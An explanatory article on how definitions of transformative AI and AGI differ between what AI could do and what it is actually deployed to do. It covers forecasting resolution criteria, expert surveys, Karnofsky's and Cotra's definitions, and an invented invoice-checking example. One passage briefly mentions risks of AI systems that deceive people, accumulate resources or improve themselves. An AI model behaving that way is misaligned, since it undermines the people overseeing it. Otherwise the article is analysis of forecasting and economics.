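# Technically feasible versus actually deployed automation in definitions of transformative AI

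## What separates work AI could do from work AI does?

Transformative AI is AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a related term for AI that can match humans across most or all cognitive or economically valuable tasks, though the exact threshold varies by author. Forecasts of when either will arrive range from a few years from now to the next century.

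Part of that spread comes from a choice that both terms leave open. Some people use a feasibility definition, which counts the milestone as reached once AI could do the specified work, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. Others use an adoption definition, which requires that AI is observably doing the work. The time between the feasibility date and the adoption date is the adoption lag. The choice of definition hardly matters if the lag is a few months, but if it is twenty years, two forecasters can agree about everything that will happen and still give dates twenty years apart.

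### How a forecast question resolves

A forecast question asks for the probability or date of a future event. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, collects forecasts from thousands of people, combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and scores each forecaster once the outcome is clear. Forecasters call the ruling on the outcome the question's resolution.

That ruling is based on the question's short resolution criteria. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* treat these criteria as central to a question because they determine how and when it will resolve. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Its administrators follow the wording, and the criteria take precedence over the background notes if the two conflict. A forecaster who goes by the spirit of a question and ignores its wording can therefore lose points even after predicting events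 correctly.

The answer to a "when" question is the date the criteria were met, even if the administrators rule later. Metaculus asked when the World Health Organization would next declare a Public Health Emergency of International Concern. The answer was 23 July 2022, the day of the declaration. A question about when the disease began to spread would have had an earlier answer.

The forecasting site Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't fit them. To avoid both, it asks question writers to apply a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant looking into the future could say definitively if the criteria came true. Adoption questions tend to pass this test, since a clairvoyant can see who is doing the work. Feasibility questions are harder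 because, if nobody ever tries the machine on the work, the clairvoyant sees nothing that shows whether it could have done it.

Metaculus also asks writers to check that a question's headline matches its resolution criteria. This is difficult with AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, points out that forecasting platforms have to replace "reaching AGI" with something concrete and checkable. The replacement is narrower and so easier to achieve, which probably makes the platforms' forecast dates earlier than those from surveys that use broader definitions.

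### Tasks and occupations

The date also depends on whether the unit of work is a task or an occupation. A task is one piece of work with a recognisable result, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays a person to do. O*NET, the United States' public database of occupations, lists 28 tasks for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, a job that about 1.6 million Americans held in 2024. They include matching order forms with invoices, processing payroll, banking cash and cheques, completing tax forms and answering the telephone. Software that matched invoices flawlessly would take over only one of these tasks, and the clerk would still have a job. The occupation as a whole becomes automatable only when all 28 tasks are.

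AI researchers' combined forecasts put machines that can do every task decades before machines that can do every occupation. One would expect the two dates to be close, since a machine able to do every task should be able to do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It asked others when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls full automation of labor (FAOL). The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

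Those 69 years are not a measure of the adoption lag, because both definitions in the survey carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Sarma and colleagues come close to treating them as one when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues do not know what produced the gap. They suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation", changed their minds after considering particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver, or taken the occupation question to be about adoption despite the instruction. If the last guess is right, even experts who are told to separate feasibility from adoption can confuse the two.

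### The steps from a test to most of the work

Between a machine that can do a task and a world in which machines do it lie several separate conditions:

1. AI does the task acceptably in a test.
2. It does the task reliably on real work, including the messy cases that a test leaves out.
3. It does so for less than a human costs.
4. The law allows it to do so.
5. Some firms use it.
6. It does most of the work.

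The order is not fixed. A firm may start using a tool while the law still requires a human signature on the result, and a tool may be cheap long before it is reliable. An adoption definition requires actual use, whether by some firms or for most of the work. A feasibility definition can set its threshold anywhere before that, and the word "feasible" does not specify where. When Grace and colleagues asked about single tasks, such as folding laundry, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. Their definitions of HLMI and FAOL add the condition that the machine be cheaper than a person. The scoring instructions in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) call for two percentages for each task. The first is the share that AI could complete to a professional standard without human help, assuming optimal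 deployment and full access to data. The second reduces that figure to allow for costs, licensing and liability rules, and the median employer's computer systems. The second figure is labelled "feasible", so a reader who had not seen the instructions would wrongly assume that it leaves out cost and law.

*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of how people on the code-sharing site GitHub configure AI agents, describes capability, available tools and actual use as roughly nested sets. Products offer only some of what AI can do, and people use only some of those products. The study also found that the occupations best placed to automate their work were not the ones doing so. This evidence comes from a single site with technically minded users, but it suggests that something besides capability governs who hands work over to AI.

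AI use by some firms also doesn't automatically lead to AI doing most of the work. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which workers must supervise AI, which takes time they could spend on other things. Above one threshold the tool is worth using, but it is worth using all the time only above a second, higher threshold. Between the two, partial adoption is stable, so most firms could use AI for a kind of work for years without AI doing most of it.

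Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, puts the relation between the two quantities into a formula:

effective automation = s(t) × d(t)

In Chen's model, s(t) is the share of all tasks that AI could technically do at time t, and d(t) is the fraction of those tasks that firms have actually automated. Chen assumes that d(t) follows an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and flattens at a ceiling, because verification, liability and integration hold firms back. At the midpoint of his assumptions, s levels off at 0.60 and d at 0.80, so AI ends up doing 48% of all tasks (0.60 × 0.80).

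On those numbers, a question asking when AI could do more than half of all tasks would eventually resolve, but one asking when AI will do more than half of them never would. This result is fragile. If s is 0.80, the top of Chen's range, the product is 0.64 and both questions resolve. Chen offers the model as a stress test and makes no forecast with it. He also counts legally required human involvement among the limits on what is "technically" automatable, so his model treats these legal requirements as limits on feasibility rather than deployment.

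The AI company Anthropic compared the tasks that language models could speed up with those people use its model Claude to do. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could speed up 94% of tasks, while people used Claude for 33%. Some of the gap may reflect what the models cannot do. Anthropic also points to legal constraints, the need for particular software, and the need for a human to verify results. For example, an outside rating lists authorising prescription refills as a task that a language model could fully speed up, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it.

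The gap between the 94% and the 33% looks wider than it is, for two reasons. The 94% covers tasks that a model could help a person finish in half the time, which is a much lower standard than a model doing them alone. The 33% leaves out every competing product. The figures therefore show that a gap exists but give little indication of its size.

### An invented example: checking invoices

This example and its dates are hypothetical. In 2026 an AI system checks a test set of invoices as accurately as trained clerks do. By 2027 it works reliably on live invoices and costs less per invoice than staff. A few firms buy it, but the law requires a human signature on every approved invoice, so a clerk still has to open each one. In 2029 the legislature drops the signature rule. Firms replace their old accounting systems one by one, and in 2033 AI does half of all invoice checking.

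Four question writers each want to know when AI will automate invoice checking, and each drafts a reasonable question.

| Wording of the question | What decides it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When will an AI system check invoices as accurately as trained clerks in a test? | Performance in a test | 2026 |
| When will AI be able to check real invoices as reliably as clerks, for less than clerks cost? | Reliability and cost | 2027 |
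| When will a firm be able to leave invoice checking to AI, lawfully and with no human signature? | Law | 2029 |
| When will AI do at least half of all invoice checking? | Share of the work done | 2033 |

The answers span seven years, even though the four writers agree on every event. The three feasibility wordings alone span three years, so labelling a question "feasibility" does not fix its date. The threshold in the adoption wording matters just as much. The answer to "When will any firm use AI to check invoices?" would be 2027, while a 90% threshold would give a date after 2033. If a fifth writer asked when AI could do half of all invoice checking if firms deployed it, the answer would be 2029 if the reader assumes the signature rule still applies and 2027 if not. None of these dates settles when AI could replace a bookkeeping clerk, because the other 27 tasks have their own dates.

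### RAND's three stages

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasts into three coarser stages. Capability existence comes when a system with the capability first exists anywhere, most likely inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when widely used products or workflows incorporate the capability, before broad effects on society appear. Societal transformation onset comes when AI begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at significant scale.

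In the invoice example, capability existence falls in 2026, and deployment falls somewhere between the first purchases in 2027 and the half-share in 2033. The example does not include the onset of transformation, because one clerical task is too small to change national statistics. In this scheme, cost and legal permission are among the factors that can delay deployment after the capability exists, rather than separate stages.

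The scheme is most useful for identifying what each forecaster is predicting. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists typically forecast economic transformation. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 may therefore both be right (the dates are only illustrative). Sarma and colleagues do not think that definitions explain all the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines.

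Anyone who accepts both predictions must also believe that AI able to do most economically valuable work at human level could exist for about fifteen years without a major effect on employment. That is a claim about cost, law and how fast organisations change, and it could be false.

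## What do the main definitions of transformative AI require?

A forecaster might expect AI to be able to do most work by 2030 but to change employment little before 2045. Which year counts as the arrival of transformative AI then depends on the definition, and often on a single verb in it. If the definition requires only that AI "can" do a job, a system that has never left the laboratory could meet it. If it requires that AI "precipitates" an economic transition, AI must already have affected the economy. The best-known definitions use different verbs, and some combine both kinds.

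### Machines that "can" do the work

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that "can carry out most human professions" and matches or beats the typical human at them. This let them ask about human-level AI without words such as "singularity", which they thought would tie the questionnaire to particular groups and opinions. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that such a machine would exist.

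Müller and Bostrom's definition requires only that such a machine exist. No employer has to use the machine, and it doesn't have to be affordable. A system that did a clerk's job at a thousand times the clerk's wage would still count as able to do that job. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that it might have been better to specify "most", which could mean most professions on a list or the professions that most working people have. If it means a list, bookkeeping clerks count no more than a profession with a few hundred members. One expert replied that they could not say what a "typical human" was. The phrase also sets an oddly low standard for skilled work, since the typical human cannot perform surgery at all.

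AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the first in the series that includes its 2023 poll of AI researchers, kept the term "high-level machine intelligence" but defined it more strictly. Katja Grace and her collaborators worried that earlier respondents had pictured a relatively low level of performance. The earlier definition required a machine that can carry out "most human professions" "at least as well" as a human, while the new one required machines that can do "every task" "better" and more cheaply than human workers. The survey told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

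The same instruction covers full automation of labor (FAOL), though less directly. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) includes it in the HLMI definition and again at the start of the questions on occupations, next to the definition of a "fully automatable" occupation. A reminder follows when respondents have to name an occupation that will be among the last to become automatable. The definition of FAOL comes after that and uses the phrase "machines could be built", but it does not repeat the instruction, so respondents have to remember it from several questions earlier.

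This questionnaire sets three different standards for what machines "can" do. HLMI requires that the machines exist, FAOL requires only that somebody could build them, and a single task requires that a top laboratory could build them within a year. Read literally, FAOL is therefore easier to reach than HLMI in this respect. AI Impacts also pointed out in 2016 that HLMI logically cannot come before FAOL, because HLMI covers every task. Respondents nevertheless predicted that FAOL would arrive decades after HLMI.

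Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents had adoption in mind, and the name "full automation of labor" may be part of the reason. It sounds like something that has taken place, and one version of the question asked how likely it was to "happen" within 10, 20 or 50 years. A respondent who forgot the instruction could easily have pictured a world in which nobody works.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

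The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, introduced its own term, "transformative AI", in 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wanted a label for AI that matters because of its effect on the world, whether or not it resembles a human mind. He gave a short definition and a detailed one.

The short definition that people usually quote describes transformative AI as AI that "precipitates a transition" at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This requires an effect on the world, so a system that has no influence outside the laboratory cannot qualify. It is less clear when transformative AI arrives, because the system has to exist before the transition it causes. One could date it to the completion of the system, to the first signs of the transition, or to the year in which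 the change has visibly reached the scale of the industrial revolution. Even someone who prefers the earliest date cannot identify it until the effects have appeared.

Karnofsky thought that the short definition left a great deal of room for judgement. AI satisfies his detailed definition by any of three routes:

- **Science.** AI is capable of doing everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology, and that technology ultimately gets wide credit as the main driver of such a transition.
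- **Jobs.** AI is capable of performing the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its total wages, or both. It does so unaided and at a cost in the same range as employing people.
- **AI-centred technology.** Surveillance, autonomous weapons or something similar becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

The jobs route is a feasibility definition with a cost condition, and AI could satisfy it even if no employer replaced anyone. The science route combines feasibility and deployment, because the AI needs only the ability to do the research, while the technology must actually go on to change the world. Karnofsky adds that AI able to do the research unaided would not necessarily do so, since human scientists might complement it and the two together might be faster. As in feasibility definitions generally, "unaided"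 describes what the system can do, not how laboratories will organise their work, so an AI that works alongside human scientists could still qualify.

A definition that counts jobs can also be met at a different date from one that counts wages. Office work in rich countries pays far more than farm work in poor ones, so AI that can only do computer work might cover half of the world's wages well before it covered half of its jobs.

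The jobs route refers to a fixed year, 2016, which keeps its target from moving. In their draft research agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal explain why a target without a date is a problem. People stop doing the tasks that machines take over and move to others, so the share of human tasks that machines can do depends on how far automation has already gone. They estimate that we have probably automated more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800, yet nobody would say that machines now do 80% of human work. If the target were always based on the tasks people currently do, it would move further away as AI advanced.

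With a fixed basket, however, someone in the 2030s would have to judge AI against jobs as they stood in 2016, some of which may no longer exist. This is awkward but manageable for a feasibility definition, because one can still ask whether a machine could do the old job. An adoption definition would make little sense, because AI can't take over a job that has already disappeared for other reasons.

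The price limit is looser than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, because a machine that cost slightly more than a worker would be "in the same range" without being cheaper. Open Philanthropy used yet another wording for the limit in a later essay contest.

Karnofsky writes that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, although he thinks AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one too. He uses the detailed definition in his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Someone who knew only the short definition would misread that forecast as a 10% chance of a new industrial revolution by 2036.

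### When the outcome is "locked in"

Open Philanthropy addressed that misreading three years later, in a footnote to *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser 2019), which is mainly about the size of the change. Muehlhauser wrote that most people who encountered the term took it to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business reports. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars.

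According to the footnote, Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that, within the next few decades, developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" an impact of that size, though it did not necessarily expect the impact to have occurred by then. Muehlhauser compares this with the industrial revolution, whose eventual effects may have been "essentially guaranteed by 1810" even though most had yet to appear.

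This third date, separate from the feasibility and adoption dates, is the point after which nothing that could realistically happen would prevent the transition. In the invented invoice example, AI can do the checking from 2027 and does half of it in 2033. Suppose colleges stop training clerks in 2030 and the last supplier of the old accounting software closes in 2031. From 2031 the transition can't practically be reversed, although people still do most of the checking.

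The lock-in date falls between the other two here, but it could come before or after both. If several rival companies were certain to build a system and nobody could stop them, the transition might be inevitable before the system existed. If governments remained able and willing to ban the system, the outcome might stay open long after AI had taken over much of the work.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) use "lock-in" for something that follows adoption, whereas lock-in in Muehlhauser's sense comes before most of the impact. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* counts a change as transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, however motivated and well resourced. The paper applies this test to a change that has already occurred. By "lock-in" it means the dependence that sets in once a technology is in very wide use, as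 with the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878 and which nobody has managed to displace.

A forecasting platform could hardly resolve a question about the lock-in date, the point after which a transformation is inevitable. Tetlock's clairvoyant could see everything that happened after 1810, but not whether it might have gone otherwise. One chronology that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce dates the change from water power to large-scale use of coal to 1770–1800 and the application of steam to textiles and railways to 1825–1850, so 1810 falls between the two. Even two centuries later, it is unclear whether the rest of the Industrial Revolution was inevitable by 1810, and Muehlhauser writes only that it "may have been". The date still matters to anyone who hopes to influence the outcome, because they can't do so afterwards.

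### Outperforming humans, and raising growth

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether this definition requires the systems to be in use depends on how one reads "outperform". In the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) like that the definition uses economic value as a yardstick, but object that it implies deployment, because a system has to be at work before anyone realises its value.

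The wording also allows a feasibility reading. "Economically valuable" describes the work, which is valuable today because people are paid to do it. "Outperform" requires a comparison, which can be made in a trial. A chess program outperforms grandmasters if it beats them in a match, even if it never enters a tournament. On this reading, the Charter's definition requires feasibility but sets no cost condition, since a system could outperform people and still cost more than they do. Both readings are defensible, so anyone forecasting "AGI as OpenAI defines it" needs to specify which one they mean.

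Definitions based on income clearly require deployment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that some people define AGI by economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits, which a company cannot earn from a system that nobody uses.

Economists also tend to define transformative AI by its effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use "transformative AI" to describe outcomes and "AGI" to describe the technology. On his blog, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports their threshold as growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, of at least three to five times its historical rate. Their draft also mentions a threshold of 30% annual growth in output, roughly ten times the industrial-age average. An economy growing 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

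Growth on that scale needs more than adoption. AI could take over half of all office work while productivity growth only doubled, which would resolve an adoption question about office work without meeting the economists' threshold. Official statistics might also fail to show when that threshold is reached. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, summarise work by Coyle and Poquiz, who find that gross domestic product does not capture free digital goods or improvements in the quality of personalised services.

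The same three economists used the term differently when they organised a conference in September 2025. They asked participants to assume that something like a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed and to work out how it would affect their area of the economy. The phrase comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and describes millions of AI systems at the level of the world's best minds. Here transformative AI meant a capability, and its effect on growth was the question. If the term had meant AI that multiplies productivity growth, transformative AI would have raised growth by definition.

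Google's definitions emphasize capability. Morris and colleagues grade systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile. The paper compares systems on each task with people who have the relevant skill, which avoids the problem with Müller and Bostrom's "typical human". Google (2025) described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", without mentioning use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the levels by Google researchers, also measures progress by cognitive abilities.

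| Definition | Words that carry the condition | Cost condition | Must anyone use the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, as Müller and Bostrom coined it | "can carry out" | None | No |
| HLMI, AI Impacts | "can accomplish" | Cheaper than human workers | No |
| FAOL, AI Impacts | "could be built" | Cheaper than human workers | No, and the machines need not exist yet |
| Karnofsky, short definition | "precipitates" | None | Yes |
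| Karnofsky, jobs route | "capable of performing" | Same range as human workers | No |
| Muehlhauser's footnote | "locked in" | None | Not on a large scale yet |
| OpenAI's Charter | "outperform" | None | Unclear |
| "Competent AGI", Morris and colleagues | Performance in a demonstration | None | No |
| Growth threshold, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | A measured rise in growth | None | Yes, throughout the economy |

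### The case for leaving deployment out

Morris and colleagues propose six principles for defining AGI, the fourth of which is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". They argue that demonstrating that a system can perform the required tasks at the required level should be enough to call it AGI. For example, defining AGI by the amount of human labour it has replaced would require deployment, while defining it by its ability to replace that labour would not. They object to requiring deployment because it introduces non-technical obstacles, such as law, social acceptance, ethics and safety.

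A definition of AGI that requires deployment can have strange consequences. If two countries had the same system and one banned it, AGI would exist only in the other. A company that withheld a system because it judged it too dangerous to release could truthfully say it had not built AGI.

Risk is a separate reason to define AGI by capability rather than deployment. Morris and colleagues note that some people use the concept to identify the point at which extreme risks begin, including the risk of systems that deceive people, accumulate resources or improve themselves. A system can have these abilities before its release, when the developer's staff are already running it and a thief could copy it. If the term is to serve as a warning, a definition that requires most firms to have bought the product gives the warning too late.

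Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish narrowly transformative, transformative and radically transformative AI, and only the radical level corresponds to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. They define all three by "potential" because nobody can say for certain beforehand whether a kind of AI will bring about a given amount of change. A regulator who has to act before the effects are known needs a property that she can check at that point. Some of the earlier definitions that they collect are similarly cautious. The political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote in 2018 of AI that "could lead to" radical changes in welfare, wealth or power.

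Those who would require deployment can object that "potential" is too easy a test to meet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone themselves write that widespread surveillance was already possible, given enough money, and that politics would do more than technology to determine whether it changed authoritarian states irreversibly. By their definition, narrowly transformative AI may therefore have existed for years without transforming anything, so the definition is of little use to a forecaster who wants to know when a change will happen.

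Danger is also a weaker reason to prefer a feasibility definition than it seems, because a system can be dangerous through one particular ability. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Such a system might be far from able to do most human work, so a definition set at "most cognitive tasks" could miss it with or without a deployment requirement. Still, adoption normally comes after feasibility, so a definition based on adoption is the worse choice for identifying danger.

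### The case for requiring it

On one view, the only convincing proof that AI can do most work is its actual use for most work, because a test contains only the cases its designers thought of. An employer who has left invoice checking to AI for a year knows things she could not have learned from a test, such as how the system handles a supplier who changes formats without warning, and what its mistakes cost. Morris and colleagues largely acknowledge these limits of testing. They discuss five tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed as a gauge of AGI, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. They write that a system that fails some of these may not be AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing them all would be sufficient.

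The other argument is that the economy responds to what firms do with AI. Agrawal and colleagues describe two models in which this matters even for extremely capable systems. In Ben Jones's model, physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would still limit the speed of innovation even with unlimited artificial intelligence. In a model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, firms at first underuse genius-level AI because managers are slow to change workflows. Such AI is most useful for non-routine problems, which most workflows are designed to avoid. Both results are theoretical, and neither measures the delay. But if they are roughly right, a finance ministry that prepared for wages to fall as soon as automation became technically feasible would be early, perhaps by years.

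Supporters of feasibility definitions can reasonably reply to the argument about tests that reliability on real work can be checked without waiting for the market. Morris and colleagues ask for "ecological validity", which means testing AI on realistic tasks that people value, even when these are harder to score automatically. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it can turn the money into $1 million over several months. This would test the AI in real, unpredictable markets without replacing any workers. The argument about tests therefore supports requiring field trials, but it does not justify a threshold such as half of all work.

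Use is imperfect evidence of what AI can do. Firms may decline a tool that works for reasons unrelated to its quality, or buy one that doesn't work and have staff quietly correct its output. In the second case, the statistics would show AI doing work it could not do unaided.

Unused AI systems do not change wages, which is a reason to forecast adoption as well as capability, but not a reason to stop tracking capability. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who favour definitions based on outcomes, warn that the economic changes may come slowly at first and then suddenly, and that economists cannot wait for the finished technology before they study it. Their indicators include benchmark scores, the share of tasks that could be automated, wages and growth, and they do not expect any one of these to mark a sharp boundary.

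### A definition with an "if implemented" clause

Some definitions include the economic consequence of transformative AI without requiring that it has happened. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) defines transformative AI as algorithms "allowing unaided machines to perform every economically valuable task better than humans", which would, "if implemented, fully automate human labor". This is a feasibility definition because the algorithms only have to make this performance possible, and full automation is what would follow if they were used. The definition has no cost condition, although full automation would presumably depend on cost. Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation, have also used counterfactual wording in their definitions.

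Growiec and colleagues then quote Karnofsky's short definition, which uses the word "precipitates", as though it expressed the same idea. Their preceding paragraph explains why it might not. There they call AI's economic impact outside narrow applications such as coding disappointing, and attribute this to adoption lags, the need for complementary investment, and the dip in productivity that often follows a new technology before the gains arrive. If those delays also applied to AI that could do everything, a system could satisfy their own sentence years before it satisfied Karnofsky's.

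Their model keeps the two ideas apart more cleanly than their prose does. They combine human cognitive work H and the work of AI into one total S, the cognitive input to the economy:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of human work. The parameter ω describes how well AI can substitute for people. If ω is below zero, S falls to zero whenever H does, however much AI there is, so AI is only a tool for people to use. If ω is between zero and one, S stays positive when H is zero, so AI could carry on alone. Growiec and colleagues say that transformative AI has arrived in this second case. Because their test concerns what would happen without human work, it can be met while people may still be doing nearly all of that work.

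Incomes depend on how much AI is in use, which is a separate variable. If β and ω are both 0.5 and each kind of work earns according to its contribution, people receive about 91% of the income from cognitive work when the economy uses one unit of AI for every hundred units of human work. They receive about 9% when it uses a hundred units of AI for every unit of human work. Transformative AI is present in both cases because ω is the same.

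## What does "if deployed" assume about the world?

Growiec and colleagues define transformative AI partly by what would happen "if implemented". Other definitions use similar phrases, such as "if deployed" or "if used wherever profitable". These counterfactual clauses describe what would happen under conditions that may not hold, so a definition can refer to AI's effects before they appear. But those effects depend on what else one imagines changing.

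Everyday counterfactuals raise the same problem. Suppose a baker wonders how much more she would earn if she opened on Sundays. If the other bakers stay closed, she gains their customers, but if they open too, she may gain very little. Her question has no answer until she specifies whether the other bakers are open too.

"If deployed" leaves several assumptions to the reader. These include whether current law applies, how long firms have to install the system, and whether they can reorganise their work around it. The reader must also decide whether one firm or every firm adopts it, how many computer chips exist to run it, what happens to wages and prices, and whether to count work that people want a human to do. Forecasters who make different assumptions are forecasting different events, even if they use the same term.

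### Growth if firms used AI wherever it paid

One of the best-known "if deployed" clauses is in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, which defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if firms used it "everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". The tenfold figure comes from the Industrial Revolution, when annual growth rose from about 0.1% before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so transformative AI would have to raise growth to 20–30%.

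The condition about profitable use makes this a feasibility definition. A company that built such a system but never deployed it would still have developed transformative AI, even if the world economy kept growing at 3%.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, Cotra told Filan (2021) that she estimates when the computation to train one particular kind of model would become affordable. That model would cause a transition like the industrial revolution if many copies of it were at work everywhere. Transformative AI could arrive earlier if a collection of specialised systems had the same effect, or later if developers lacked the right training data. The year she forecasts is therefore when somebody could pay for the training, which may be before anyone has trained the system, let alone deployed it.

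She also described the model as one that would double the economy within a couple of years "if you dropped it into the world today". The word "today" matters because a new system's effect depends on the economy it enters. If weaker AI had raised growth to 15% by 2040, a system that would have transformed the world of 2021 might add little. A tenfold acceleration from that 2040 rate would mean growth of 150% a year. A growth definition therefore needs a reference date, just as Karnofsky's jobs route needs its fixed basket of 2016 jobs.

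Restatements of the definition can easily drop the condition. Cotra herself later writes in her draft that if someone develops transformative AI in a given year, the world economy will more than double within four years, which is true only if firms put it to use almost immediately. Her colleague Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives Cotra's definition as "AI which drives" growth of about 20–30% a year, which requires the growth to happen.

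The difference affects Davidson's argument. He asked whether economics gives a good reason to dismiss Cotra's estimates of about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 80% by 2100. He reasons that strong grounds for expecting 3% growth until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century. This follows from his paraphrase but not from Cotra's definition, because growth could stay at 3% if the law or slow-moving firms kept a capable system out of use. He finds no good economic reason to dismiss the estimates, and that conclusion still holds, because restoring "if deployed" makes them even harder to dismiss. But anyone who relies on the paraphrase will think Cotra saw a 50% chance of 20–30% growth by 2050, a much stronger claim than hers.

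A commenter on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, changed the meaning of Cotra's condition by adding the word "and", quoting it as "used everywhere [and] that it would be economically profitable to use it". In the original, firms use the AI only where it is profitable. With the added word, the definition assumes both that firms use it everywhere and that doing so is profitable, so a system too expensive for anyone to use would qualify as easily as a cheap one.

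The same commenter notes that it may be unclear when software has "caused" an acceleration. Growth could rise tenfold while software's share of the economy stayed the same, with software as one of several necessary causes. Settling this would require comparing the actual world with one that had everything except the AI, which adds a second counterfactual to the definition.

### Current law or amended law

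Cotra's condition mentions profit but not law, so the date in the hypothetical invoice example could be either 2027 or 2029, depending on whether the reader sets aside the signature rule.

Researchers disagree about whether legal constraints count as limits on technical feasibility. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI progress beyond human level, states that legal and regulatory constraints "go beyond technical feasibility" and leaves them outside its scope. Chen counts legally required human involvement among the limits on what is technically automatable. The word "technical" therefore does not show whether legal constraints are taken into account.

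Setting aside all law would go too far. Some rules, such as the signature rule, require a person to do the work. Others set a standard for the result, such as how much weight a bridge must bear. An AI that designs bridges that collapse can't do an engineer's job, with or without a building code. For a question about capability, the most sensible reading keeps the standards for the result and drops the requirement that a human produce it. For a question about next year's wages, it makes more sense to keep both, because employers will have to obey both.

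### Time to integrate, and permission to reorganise

Two years later, Davidson used a more careful clause in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asks how long it will take to get from AI that could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. AI could readily automate a task if it would be profitable for organisations to do the necessary engineering and change their workflows, and if they could finish within one year by making it a priority.

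Suppose two systems check invoices equally accurately. One connects to a firm's existing accounting software in three months, while the other requires new software that takes two years to install. By Davidson's definition, only the first system can readily do the task. With a three-year limit, both could. Changing the time limit can therefore change the feasibility date even when the AI's accuracy stays the same.

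The phrase about priorities excludes another kind of delay. A firm may need only eight months of work to adopt a tool but take four years because its managers are busy, its budget is fixed and its staff are reluctant. Davidson counts only the eight months, which he calls the "necessary deployment lag". He distinguishes this from the actual lag, which he expects better AI to shorten.

Whether firms may reorganise their work is just as important. Davidson cites a 2018 study by Brynjolfsson, which found that machine learning could do some tasks in most occupations but fully automate few of them, and that firms usually have to redesign jobs to benefit. If workflows stay exactly as they are, AI has to take over everything the worker did, including answering emails, joining meetings and noticing when a colleague has forgotten something. Cotra's "virtual human" could do this, because it can do what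 a human worker could do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought such a system would be enough for transformative AI but more than was strictly necessary.

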